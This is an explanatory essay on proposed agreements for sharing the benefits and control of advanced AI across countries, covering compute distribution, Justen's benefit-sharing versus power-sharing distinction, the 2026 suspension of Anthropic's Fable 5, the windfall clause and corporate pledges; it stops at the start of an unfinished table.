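# Benefit-sharing and power-sharing agreements over advanced AI, and the states and populations they leave out

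## Who builds advanced AI and who is left out

Benefit-sharing and power-sharing agreements over advanced artificial intelligence would commit the companies and governments that control the most capable AI systems to give others some of the money, access or control those systems bring. Most exist only as proposals. In some, a single company pledges part of its future profits. In others, rival states promise each other a share of what the first of them to build a very powerful system gains from it. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the leading systems. The proposals are attempts to settle what the two countries owe, or would be wise to offer, each other and some 190 other states.

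The idea of sharing the benefits of advanced AI is older than the systems themselves. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, ended his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with what he called the common good principle. Cullen O'Keefe, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained in a 2019 talk that under this principle people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. He and his colleagues wanted a version that a company could sign, so they proposed the windfall clause, a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had by then made a looser promise in its 2018 charter. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) notes that the charter's first principle is "broadly distributed benefits" and that Google DeepMind, Google's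 AI laboratory, also describes its mission as making AI benefit everyone.

Principles like these don't commit anyone to a specific amount or settle who makes the decisions. O'Keefe told his audience that his project covered the benefits of AI but not control of it, though he granted that one might reasonably want humanity to control AI collectively.

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was frontier AI that year but is now far behind the most capable systems.

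Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that multiplied the pace of invention by taking over most scientific research would qualify, even if people still did all the nursing and plumbing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful work that people can do, and more cheaply. A system that proves hard theorems but cannot do warehouse work is not AGI. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters when drafting an agreement, because AI profits could become enormous well before AI can do every job.

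An aligned AI reliably does what the people it answers to intend, whoever they are and whoever gains. A model that runs a mining company exactly as its owner wishes is aligned even if it makes only that owner rich. It is uncertain whether developers can achieve even this much. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal) will keep to their instructions. Maria Ressa, one of its two chairs, told reporters in New York that no expert today can promise that the most advanced systems will do what people instruct them to do (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

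Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer the public's questions. It can be done with fewer and older chips than training a large model requires, which is why some countries can host inference but not training.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds them can run the model without asking its maker. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a hospital in Nairobi with enough hardware can download one and keep using it whatever DeepSeek later decides. API (application programming interface) access means using a model over the internet while it runs on its owner's machines. The owner can monitor, limit or cut off that use. A bank in Lagos that sends its customers' questions to a model on OpenAI's servers has API access,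 and would lose it if OpenAI closed the account.

Much of the argument about sharing is over whether a country receives a proprietary model, whose maker keeps the weights, or an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. In the UN panel's comparison, outside users have no control over a proprietary model, while its maker has the best chance of stopping misuse, though the panel judges even that insufficient at present. Users can adapt an open-weight model to their own language or trade and keep sensitive data at home, and the maker cannot take it back. However, the maker also cannot see what people do with it or step in when somebody retrains it to remove the safeguards.

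### Who holds the models and the chips

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) sort AI developers by country in *Position*, their paper in favor of taxing the use of AI. They list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the US and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and put Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates in a second rank. Dennis and colleagues call the countries that host the top companies "frontier AI states". In January 2025 they applied the term chiefly to the US and China, but noted that firms in France, Canada and the UAE were trying to catch up and might bring their countries into the group.

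The best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by a matter of months, so an outsider with the hardware to run them is less far behind than a list of leading companies would suggest. Hardware is harder to get than the models and more unevenly distributed, as these three counts show.

| What was counted | United States | China | Rest of the world | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 | UN panel |
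| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | UN panel |
| Public cloud regions renting out AI chips, October 2023 | 22 | 27 | 52 | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |

Private firms made 91% of the 2025 models. As the panel observes, companies therefore make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and a government that promised other countries a share of frontier AI would mostly not own what it was promising.

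The last row of the table seems to conflict with the second because it puts China ahead of the US. It comes from *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, the first attempt to map the AI chips that anybody can rent worldwide. The paper covers the six largest public cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). It lists each of their "cloud regions", which are clusters of linked data centres near a city, and which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent there. It found 187 regions in 39 countries, and AI chips in 101 of those regions, across 30 countries.

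Their method gives a region with a few old chips the same weight as one with thousands of new ones. Accounting for the type of chip corrects much of this distortion. In October 2023 customers could rent the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, only in eight American regions and one Dutch region. Most Chinese regions offered the V100, which dates from 2017, in part because American export controls had cut China off from better chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues could not find out how many chips each region held, since cloud companies treat that as highly confidential, and they left out custom chips such as Google's. The specialists they interviewed generally agreed that American regions were likely to hold more chips of any given type, so a full count would probably have widened the American lead. The panel's 75% figure supports this, though it too is incomplete, since it covers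 only the clusters that researchers know about.

This census introduced terms that later writers have adopted. Compute North countries host chips fit for training AI models. Compute South countries host chips more useful for running models that others have trained. Compute Desert countries, the great majority, host no public cloud AI chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues drew the lines this way because a state can enforce its rules far more easily on machines in its own territory than on machines abroad. Irwin and colleagues use the first two terms more loosely, with Compute North meaning countries that have priority access to the chips and Compute South meaning countries that have to rent from them, so the meaning of "Compute South" can vary between sources.

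A later count, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found higher totals but the same pattern. It covers 225 cloud regions, of which 132, spread across 33 countries, have AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries can train models and nine can only run them. The most widely repeated figure is 32 countries with data centres suited to advanced AI work, which *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's digital technology agency, the ITU, attributes to Oxford researchers. The counts presumably differ because of when they were made and what the researchers included. On either figure, about five countries in six have no such data centre.

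Hosting a data centre also gives a country only limited control over the computing inside it. According to the same ITU report, American and Chinese companies account for more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. A country can thus belong to the Compute North even if a company in Seattle or Hangzhou owns every AI chip on its soil. The country's courts and inspectors have jurisdiction over the building, but the company decides who rents the machines and when to replace them.

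The US does not control every step of chip production. The UN panel names three companies that each supply 80% or more of the world market at their step of the chain. Nvidia, in the US, designs the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced ones. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines TSMC needs to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Although the Netherlands has no developer that rivals OpenAI, no frontier developer could keep expanding for long if ASML stopped shipping these machines.

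### Who is outside

Middle powers are countries with real resources and influence but no frontier AI developer to match those of the US or China. They include the Netherlands, France, Canada and the UAE. They have money, universities, electricity and sometimes part of the supply chain, but they tend to lack the means to judge the AI systems they buy. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or participate meaningfully in governing them. Several of the larger economies have responded by paying for compute at home.

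Middle powers do well at using AI, as distinct from building it. Microsoft publishes quarterly estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI tool, meaning one that produces text, images or code on request. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar en el mundo* (2026) reports that the world share was 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, up one percentage point from the previous quarter. The UAE came first with 73.3% and Singapore second with 64.3%. The share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap had grown. A little over five billion people are of working age, so the world share fits the UN panel's statement that over a billion people use conversational AI every week.

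Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised data about the use of its own products, adjusted for each country's devices and internet connections. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) states that relying on this one source may introduce bias. According to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish trade article, the second-quarter count also misses some newer AI services, and the wider coverage planned for the next edition should raise China's rate in particular. If Microsoft includes China in the Global South, as most such groupings do, the true gap between north and south is somewhat smaller than the published one.

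The gap in AI use would still be wide, and it follows income. The technical report, which covers 147 economies, found a strong correlation between a country's use of AI and its GDP. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, an earlier edition of the series, found that use drops most sharply among countries with a GDP below $20,000 per person, and that it is under 10% in some of the least developed countries of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. But in Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for a model to learn from, fewer people use AI than income and internet access would predict. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and according to the UN panel, developers build and test their models for a small fraction of them. The panel also reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English.

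Many poor people who have internet access use AI, which Microsoft interprets as a sign of substantial unmet demand. But ITU (2026) estimated in November 2026 that 2 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, were not using the internet, while 6.3 billion (76%) were. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still saying that a third of humanity was offline (WAM, 2026). In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Cheaper or more generous API access would not by itself let the other two thirds of people in the poorest countries use AI themselves.

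Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile signal. ITU estimates that 97% of the world's people are covered by at least a 3G network, so at least a fifth have coverage but do not use the internet. Price is one reason. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income in the median country and 6.1% in the median least developed country, against an international affordability target of 2%. Phone ownership is also limited in low-income countries, where only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. Worldwide, 74% of women are online, compared with 79% of men, and the gap between rural and urban areas is much larger, at 63% compared with 82%. If a government accepted free access to a frontier model on behalf of its population, in many countries the people able to use it would mostly live in towns and cities.

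Many of the same countries are also absent from the major forums on AI governance. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take part in none of them. The UN panel repeated the number in July 2026, and UNCTAD was still using it in August (WAM, 2026). Fewer than a third of developing countries, and only 12% of the least developed, have a national AI strategy.

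The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, has a wider reach. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* went to all 193 member states beforehand and served as the common starting point. A second Dialogue should follow in New York in May 2027. Attendance alone may not give a country much influence. The panel sees the divide as one of capacity to influence how AI develops, and says that a country that depends on foreign models and data centres can gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

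The last group left out lives inside the leading countries. The US has the best models and three quarters of the known large-scale computing power, but Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranked it 21st in use, with 31.3% of working-age people using AI. The technology may already be hurting some American workers. The UN panel reports a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among those aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can lead to different results under different institutions. However, a difference between two countries could have other causes, and most of the research so far comes from rich, English-speaking places.

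## Sharing benefits and sharing power

A country can gain the use of AI while losing control over it, so an agreement that gives it something valuable may still be bad for it. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) classifies what a leading state could offer others by how it affects power. He defines benefit-sharing as passing on gains from AI without significantly changing the balance of power between giver and receiver, and power-sharing as strengthening the receiver enough to change that balance. Paying for another country's hospitals out of AI profits would normally be benefit-sharing. Justen's examples of power-sharing are giving another state the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology, or a veto over the development and use of frontier AI.

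Justen's essay is about what the US government could offer other states in return for something it wants. An ally might work to stop the spread of AI weapons in exchange for monitored access to American models. If the US wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, money or access would probably not be enough. China might fear that the US would keep the technology and break the agreement, leaving China with little in return for a major sacrifice.

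In their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis and colleagues define benefit-sharing much more widely, as any effort to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits, regardless of how it affects power. They even suggest "sharing governance", meaning a real part for poorer countries in decisions about AI, as another form of benefit-sharing. Suppose the US gave Kenya enough chips, engineers and data to build a competitive model. That would be ambitious benefit-sharing under the GovAI definition but power-sharing under Justen's, because Kenya would no longer need American companies for its models. A politician who promises "benefit-sharing" could therefore mean either this kind of transfer or a discount on chatbot subscriptions.

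In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) offer a third definition of benefit-sharing, as fair distribution of, and access to, AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". They want a single framework to redistribute money, transfer technology and skills, and prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. Their definition can include much of what Justen would call power-sharing, as long as it is safe.

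Wiaterek and Snoeij, two of the contributors to that framework, had earlier objected to the vocabulary itself. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), they argued that "sharing" can be another name for dependency, and that "benefits" hides the extractive origins of the profits. They pointed to global health, where countries that supply genetic material for research usually fail to get the resulting products, and to space, where most countries have been left behind despite a UN call to benefit all humankind. In both fields, poorer countries had a promise and little means of enforcing it, though two fields don't prove that benefit-sharing always fails. Justen's distinction is useful here because it separates promising countries goods from giving them the means to insist on those goods.

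### What can be shared, and why

Dennis and colleagues divide the things a giver could share into development resources, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds.

Development resources are chips, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. One way to share them is a common pool of computing power, which several states would fund together, as European states did for the particle physics laboratory CERN, and which researchers would apply to use. A university in Ghana could then train a model in a local language without buying any chips. The pool would not supply any skilled people, data or knowledge of training methods the university lacked, and Dennis and colleagues stress that each resource is of little use without the others. Skilled people are especially hard to keep. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

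Sharing access means letting more people use systems that somebody else has built. A company could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do for other products. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least 20% of average annual income in a low-income country. A lower price would give people there a working system without the cost of developing one, but the company would keep the weights and could change the terms later. Dennis and colleagues doubt that companies would cut prices by much, since some were reportedly losing money already and customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the discount. They also concede that the effort may be unnecessary, because the cost of using a model of a given quality was falling fast and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open-weight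 Llama 2.

Financial proceeds can come from companies, for example through a windfall clause, or from public bodies. One proposal is for a public fund to buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would gain value as the companies did, so it would presumably have the most to pay out when AI was disrupting the most jobs. Money is the most flexible benefit, because a government can spend it on vaccines or on computing. But it gives recipients no say in how companies develop AI, and they cannot buy a chip or a model if its owner refuses to sell or the owner's government blocks the sale.

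The choice among these depends on the motive, and GovAI identifies three. One is to promote growth and development in poorer countries. Only 17% of the targets for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals were on course for 2030, and if AI can help with the rest, it matters little who owns the model. Cheap access or cash may be enough.

Others want technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, without undue outside control. Development resources suit this goal best. Dennis and colleagues note in their summary that money may not address this concern at all, and cheap access could make matters worse by discouraging local alternatives.

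Leading states also have geopolitical aims. They may offer benefits so that others adopt safety standards, or so that a rival has less to lose by falling behind in a race. They may share defensive tools because an unprotected neighbour endangers everyone. The US already gives China satellite-tracking data, since a collision in orbit would hurt both. Leading states may also want partners. China made "shared benefits" one of the three fundamental principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* presents U.S. partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia as possible prototypes for other countries, and warns that the opportunity for such partnerships may be shrinking as China improves its own chips and cloud services.

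*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that many international agreements on benefits look more like deals than gifts. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries that provide genetic resources are supposed to get a share of what others make from them. People with different motives can therefore support the same agreement and judge its results in opposite ways. If a country comes to rely on American models, an advocate of self-determination will consider that a failure, while an official in Washington may consider it a success.

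### How a giver keeps or yields power

Many arrangements fall between a chatbot account and a copy of the weights. Most of the settings in this table come from Justen's list, which is the fullest.

| Setting | Leaves more power with the giver | Passes more power to the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Form of access | API on the giver's machines | Model weights |
| Monitoring | Giver watches use in real time | Little or no oversight |
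| Revocability | Giver can end access at any time | Giver cannot take it back |
| Age of model | One to three generations old | Current best |
| Range of tasks | One field, such as medicine | General-purpose |
| Speed and copies | Slow, few copies at once | Full speed, many copies |
| Chips | Use of chips, perhaps only to run models | Ownership of chips fit for training |
| Decisions | Briefings and advice | A binding vote or a veto |

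Several of these settings are decided together. A giver that provides access through an API keeps control of monitoring, speed and revocation, but loses control of all three if it hands over the weights.

A licensed intermediary is one compromise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a US-led partnership of allies that would train a frontier model together. Users in the member states could reach the model through a central API, or the partnership could transfer it to a licensed organisation in each state, which would adapt it and run a national API. Whoever ran a central API could cut off a whole country. A national licensee would hold its own copy of the model, so to stop the service the partnership would have to rely on the licensee to obey its licence.

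The model's age matters only relative to what the receiver could get elsewhere. Since the best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by months, a donated two-year-old model could be less useful than one the receiver can download for free. Justen had in mind a future where the US government works closely with the leading companies and restricts what they sell. In that case, even an old restricted model might be better than anything on the market.

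Limits on speed and the number of copies affect some uses far more than others. A ministry that drafts letters with AI would barely notice a slow connection, but a research institute that wanted to test drug candidates with thousands of copies of a model in parallel would lose most of the value if it could run only a few.

Providers can also limit how the chips they share are used. They might lend computing power only for running existing models, or supply chips with built-in mechanisms that block training above a certain size. According to Dennis and colleagues, substantial research is still needed to show whether such mechanisms are feasible. The mechanisms would also let outsiders constrain what a country does with its own hardware, which advocates of self-determination want to avoid.

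### Hard cases

A government that spends $4 billion a year might get half of it from a foreign AI fund. If the giver decides each year whether to renew the payment, the government will hesitate to oppose it. This shifts power towards the giver, and neither of Justen's terms fits well. The transfer is not quite benefit-sharing, because it changes the balance of power, and it is not power-sharing, because it does not empower the receiver against the giver. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around a benefit may end up more vulnerable after losing it than if it had never received it.

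Suppose the giver instead pays $40 billion once, irrevocably, into an endowment that the receiver controls. At a 5% return it yields the same $2 billion a year, but no one can threaten to withhold it. The government could build power stations, train engineers and buy chips. Justen accepts that very lucrative, irrevocable payments start to look like power-sharing. But his definition compares only giver and receiver, so it might miss power that the receiver gains over other countries. An endowment of this size would hardly worry the US, but it could alarm a neighbouring country if the government spent it on drones.

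If the provider can cut off free access overnight, that access is benefit-sharing at best. Events in June 2026 showed how quickly access can be lost, although in that case it was commercial. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the US, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Key (2026) writes in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that the company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

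The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks itself and address them, tell officials about any malicious activity it found, and contribute to standards for later models. The foreign users had no part in these terms. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models* (Financial Express) reports that Indian companies had gained early access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing only days before losing it. Mythos 5 returned first to a select group of more than 100 companies and institutions.

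The foreign users could not have prevented the cut-off by behaving well. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world’s best AI model* suggests that the administration may have used export controls mainly against Anthropic, with which it was quarrelling, in which case the harm to foreigners was incidental. Anthropic wanted to keep serving them. A company can therefore keep a promise of access only if its government allows it. The damage was small because, as Key points out, Fable 5 had been out for only a few days. After several years, hospitals and tax offices might have depended on it.

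Non-voting shares are harder to take away than an API account. A state that owned them outright could sell them and spend the money freely. But dividends would depend on the company making a profit and choosing to pay them, and the state would have no say over what the company built or released. It would also have a reason to avoid strict regulation or heavy taxes on the company, since these could reduce the value of its shares. Unless the stake were enormous, this would be benefit-sharing rather than power-sharing.

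Hosting a data centre often gives the receiver less power than it seems to. For example, the Emirati company G42 is to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in the Emirates, but the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The UAE has authority over the site, but under the nationality principle in international law, the US can claim authority over the operators because they are American.

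This arrangement is common. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the US. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of total investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up only 11% of total value. These figures are rough because the data stop in 2024 and probably underrepresent Chinese projects. The researchers also could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, so the American share may well be higher than 48%.

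A claim of authority does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome depends on enforcement, on the company's cooperation and on existing agreements. The host government could send police to take the building and the chips, but it would perhaps lack the staff, software or replacement parts to keep them working. Running Fable 5 in Abu Dhabi would also not have exempted Emirati users from the June order, which applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

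Companies now sell products meant to ease this worry. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys "sovereign AI" packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. These packages increase domestic control over computing infrastructure, data and local versions of models, but they often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it.

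How much power a board seat carries depends on the voting rules and who holds the other seats. Justen would count a seat as power-sharing only if it carried significant decision-making power. If a nine-member board decides by simple majority, and the giver holds five seats and always votes as a bloc, the receiver's representative can vote but never change a result. The seat still gives the receiver information. The receiver may learn of a dangerous model months before its release, and can use that time to prepare or to object in public. If the board needed unanimity to release a model, the same seat would give the receiver a veto.

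### What the receiver can build

How much power a gift transfers depends on what the recipient can do with it, as well as on whether the giver can revoke it. Suppose the US gives France and Malawi 10,000 training chips each, outright. France has the engineers, electricity and companies to train models on them, so it would become a slightly stronger competitor. Malawi would first need the power supply and the specialists. Until it had them, its best option might be to let a foreign company run the chips, which would return much of the control to foreigners. If the US instead kept 10,000 chips in an American data centre and let both countries use them only to run models, the balance of power would stay roughly the same.

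Revocable access can also have lasting benefits. A country that uses an API for two years to write software, design medicines and train its engineers keeps the results when access ends. It might even use the model's answers to help train its own model. A giver can limit this by contract, and Dennis and colleagues mention two conditions that would have this effect: a ban on developing competing models and a requirement to use only the provider's cloud services. Under such terms, even generous access to a current model would do little to make the receiver more independent.

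A receiver can improve its position without matching the US or China. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a country should control a deliberately small amount of hardware, especially computing power pooled with other countries, so that it can reverse its dependence on foreign AI. Without this fallback, whoever controls the chips and models can disregard the country's rules when they matter most. A health ministry with enough computing power to run an open-weight model could lose access to a better American service on Friday and still have a usable system on Monday, if it had tested the replacement beforehand.

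## Sharing money through pledges, taxes and funds

Money is the easiest benefit to send abroad, and the windfall clause is the most detailed plan for sending it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) bases a company's promised donations on its annual pre-tax profits. It uses 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, as a rough threshold for a "windfall".

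The trigger is tied to world output because a fixed sum could be badly wrong by the time a company reached it. A profit of $1 trillion is 1% of a $100 trillion economy. If AI made the economy five times larger, the same profit would be only 0.2% of it, and the company might be one large firm among many.

### How much a company would owe

The payments work like income tax. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company always keeps more by earning more, even when it crosses a threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues offered their rates as an illustration, not a firm proposal. Here is the calculation for a company that earns 2% of world output when world output is $100 trillion.

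| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the slice | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1 trillion | $200 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $209 billion on a profit of $2 trillion, a little over 10%. If it earned 1% of world output, or $1 trillion, it would owe $9 billion. That is less than 1% of its profit, roughly the share a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity.

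Payments in the second bracket are deliberately small. A company that has made modest payments for years will struggle to argue in court that it never meant to be bound, and the people who distribute the money get practice before the sums become huge. In 2018, only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, would have owed anything. Apple's profits, at about 0.06% of world output, were too low to require a payment.

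*Predistribution over Redistribution*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, argues that the payments start too late. A company with profits above 1% of world output would have the money and influence to get out of a contract it disliked. Governments would probably act before a company grew that large. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the US broke it up.

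The essay also understates how much the clause would require. It puts the donation of a company earning 10% of world output at about 1.81% of profits, but under the brackets above the company would owe 1.81% of *world output*, or about 18% of its profits. The objection about timing still holds after this correction. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the rule of law might not hold against such a powerful company. They suggest that the contract could require the company to pay the recipients' legal fees, or to give the recipients any AI that would help the company in court. But a company that could ignore the rest of the contract could presumably ignore those terms too.

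### Why directors could sign it

A promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars looks like a breach of the duties company directors owe to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many of the largest American corporations are incorporated. Delaware allows corporate gifts, and under the business judgment rule its courts seldom second-guess directors who had grounds to think a decision served the company.

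The gift must still be reasonable in size. Delaware courts use the federal tax deduction for corporate giving, which is capped at 10% of taxable income, as a guide but not a hard limit. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, they upheld a museum gift that one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

A windfall payment could be far larger than that, but a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge a grant of stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay from a company worth $100 million, but the grant was probably reasonable when Facebook made it.

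O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost of a pledge for a company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it earned that much, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounting at 10% a year and multiplying by the 1% chance gives a present cost of about $650 million. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in the same dollars. In return, the pledge might make it easier for the company to hire researchers and make a government less likely to seize its assets.

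That result depends heavily on the windfall being unlikely and far off. With a 10% chance, a ten-year wait and everything else unchanged, the same method gives a present cost of about $170 billion, which no board could justify as a goodwill expense. The clause is therefore easiest to sign when it is least likely to pay out. O'Keefe and colleagues saw this and called the project time-sensitive. A leading developer would find it much harder to claim a 1% chance of a windfall in 2026 than in 2019.

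Once a company has signed, shareholders would normally have three years to challenge the decision, and O'Keefe and colleagues think a court would be very unlikely to cancel the rights of a charity that had done nothing wrong. Their analysis of China is much less detailed, and they stress that none of them is an expert in Chinese law. Under China's Company Law, businesses must "bear social responsibilities", which seems more favorable to corporate giving than Delaware's rules, but nobody can enforce that provision.

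### Ways round the promise

Multinationals often avoid tax by moving profits on paper to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. This should not work against a well-drafted windfall clause, which would bind the parent company and count every subsidiary's profits, wherever earned. The company could not empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because the law requires it to allow for its debts before it pays shareholders. Selling the AI to a company that had not signed the clause would not help much either, because the sale price would count as profit.

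A harder problem is that a company can be very valuable without reporting much profit. An AI developer that spends nearly all its revenue on researchers, chips and the next model would owe little or nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues mention unnecessary capital spending as a way a company might avoid paying, and suggest market value as another basis for the payments, because shareholders would resist attempts to lower it. But then the company might owe billions in a year when it made a loss.

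### Who would get the money

O'Keefe and colleagues left the method of distributing the money mostly open but sketched three possibilities. In the first, experts from several countries would give grants to whatever projects did the most for human welfare, but could not approve grants that mainly helped their own countries. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third is a fund that would pay teams to apply AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

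Sharing $209 billion a year equally among some 8.2 billion people would give each person about $25. Giving it only to the poorest billion would provide $209 each, a large sum in the poorest countries, but most of the world would then receive nothing and might stop defending the scheme.

Donors would keep some influence. Because the clause needs willing signatories, O'Keefe and colleagues would consider letting companies help decide how to spend the money and requiring grant recipients to publicise the company's role. The trust might also buy the company's assets, which would return part of the money to the company's investors. As safeguards, they propose written reasons for major decisions, elections for some of the decision-makers, and a contractual right for outsiders to sue managers who misuse the funds. Any shares given to recipients instead of cash would carry no votes.

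The clause's main advantage over ordinary corporate tax is that the money would cross borders by default. However, a private contract cannot stop the company's home government from taxing the windfall first. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a fair global tax, but not a poorly designed national one, replace the clause. They suggest that an independent international body could judge which kind a tax is, though the US Congress would have no duty to follow its judgment.

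### What companies have promised instead

No AI developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. The closest thing was OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure of 2019, which limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and left anything beyond that to the company's non-profit parent. OpenAI abandoned the cap when it restructured in October 2025. According to OpenAI's announcement, the parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It would also receive more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

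A shareholding like this has value from the first day, so it avoids the late trigger. But if OpenAI earned profits on the scale the windfall clause covers, the foundation would get roughly a quarter of the gains, whereas under the old cap it would eventually have received nearly all of them. The foundation's board, not the public, chooses what to fund and in which countries.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued to force it back into its non-profit form and sought $150 billion in damages, which he promised to give to charity. Cravath (2026), an American law firm, reports that the jury found his claims came too late under the statute of limitations, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's early promises bound it. Such time limits would protect a windfall clause from shareholders who sue too late, but they can also defeat someone trying to hold a company to a public purpose.

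Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. These gifts could be very large, and the founders can direct them to any country, but the pledges are personal and do not bind the company. The AI Pledge for Humanity, which has over 1,000 signers, is a looser public promise to share AI-related gains and support an unconditional basic income.

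Some private money already crosses borders. The Gates Foundation has committed $1 billion over two years to AI projects, according to the Bulgarian report *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара* in 24 Chasa. Health and education get about $400 million each, and farming and data in neglected languages get about $100 million each. The foundation and OpenAI have also jointly pledged $50 million for clinics in Rwanda. Mark Suzman, who runs the foundation, conceded that these sums are a small fraction of what technology companies spend on their commercial products.

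Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation have joined 57 other partners in an effort to make AI work in more languages. A secretariat will track what each partner promised, but in September the coalition was still settling its governance. A Rwandan clinic may benefit greatly, but Rwanda's government has no claim on the money if a donor withdraws.

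### Taxing AI where people use it

The remaining proposals do not all wait for a company to volunteer. They differ most in who collects and how far the money travels.

| Plan | Who collects | Who gets the money | Does it leave the developer's home country? |
|---|---|---|---|
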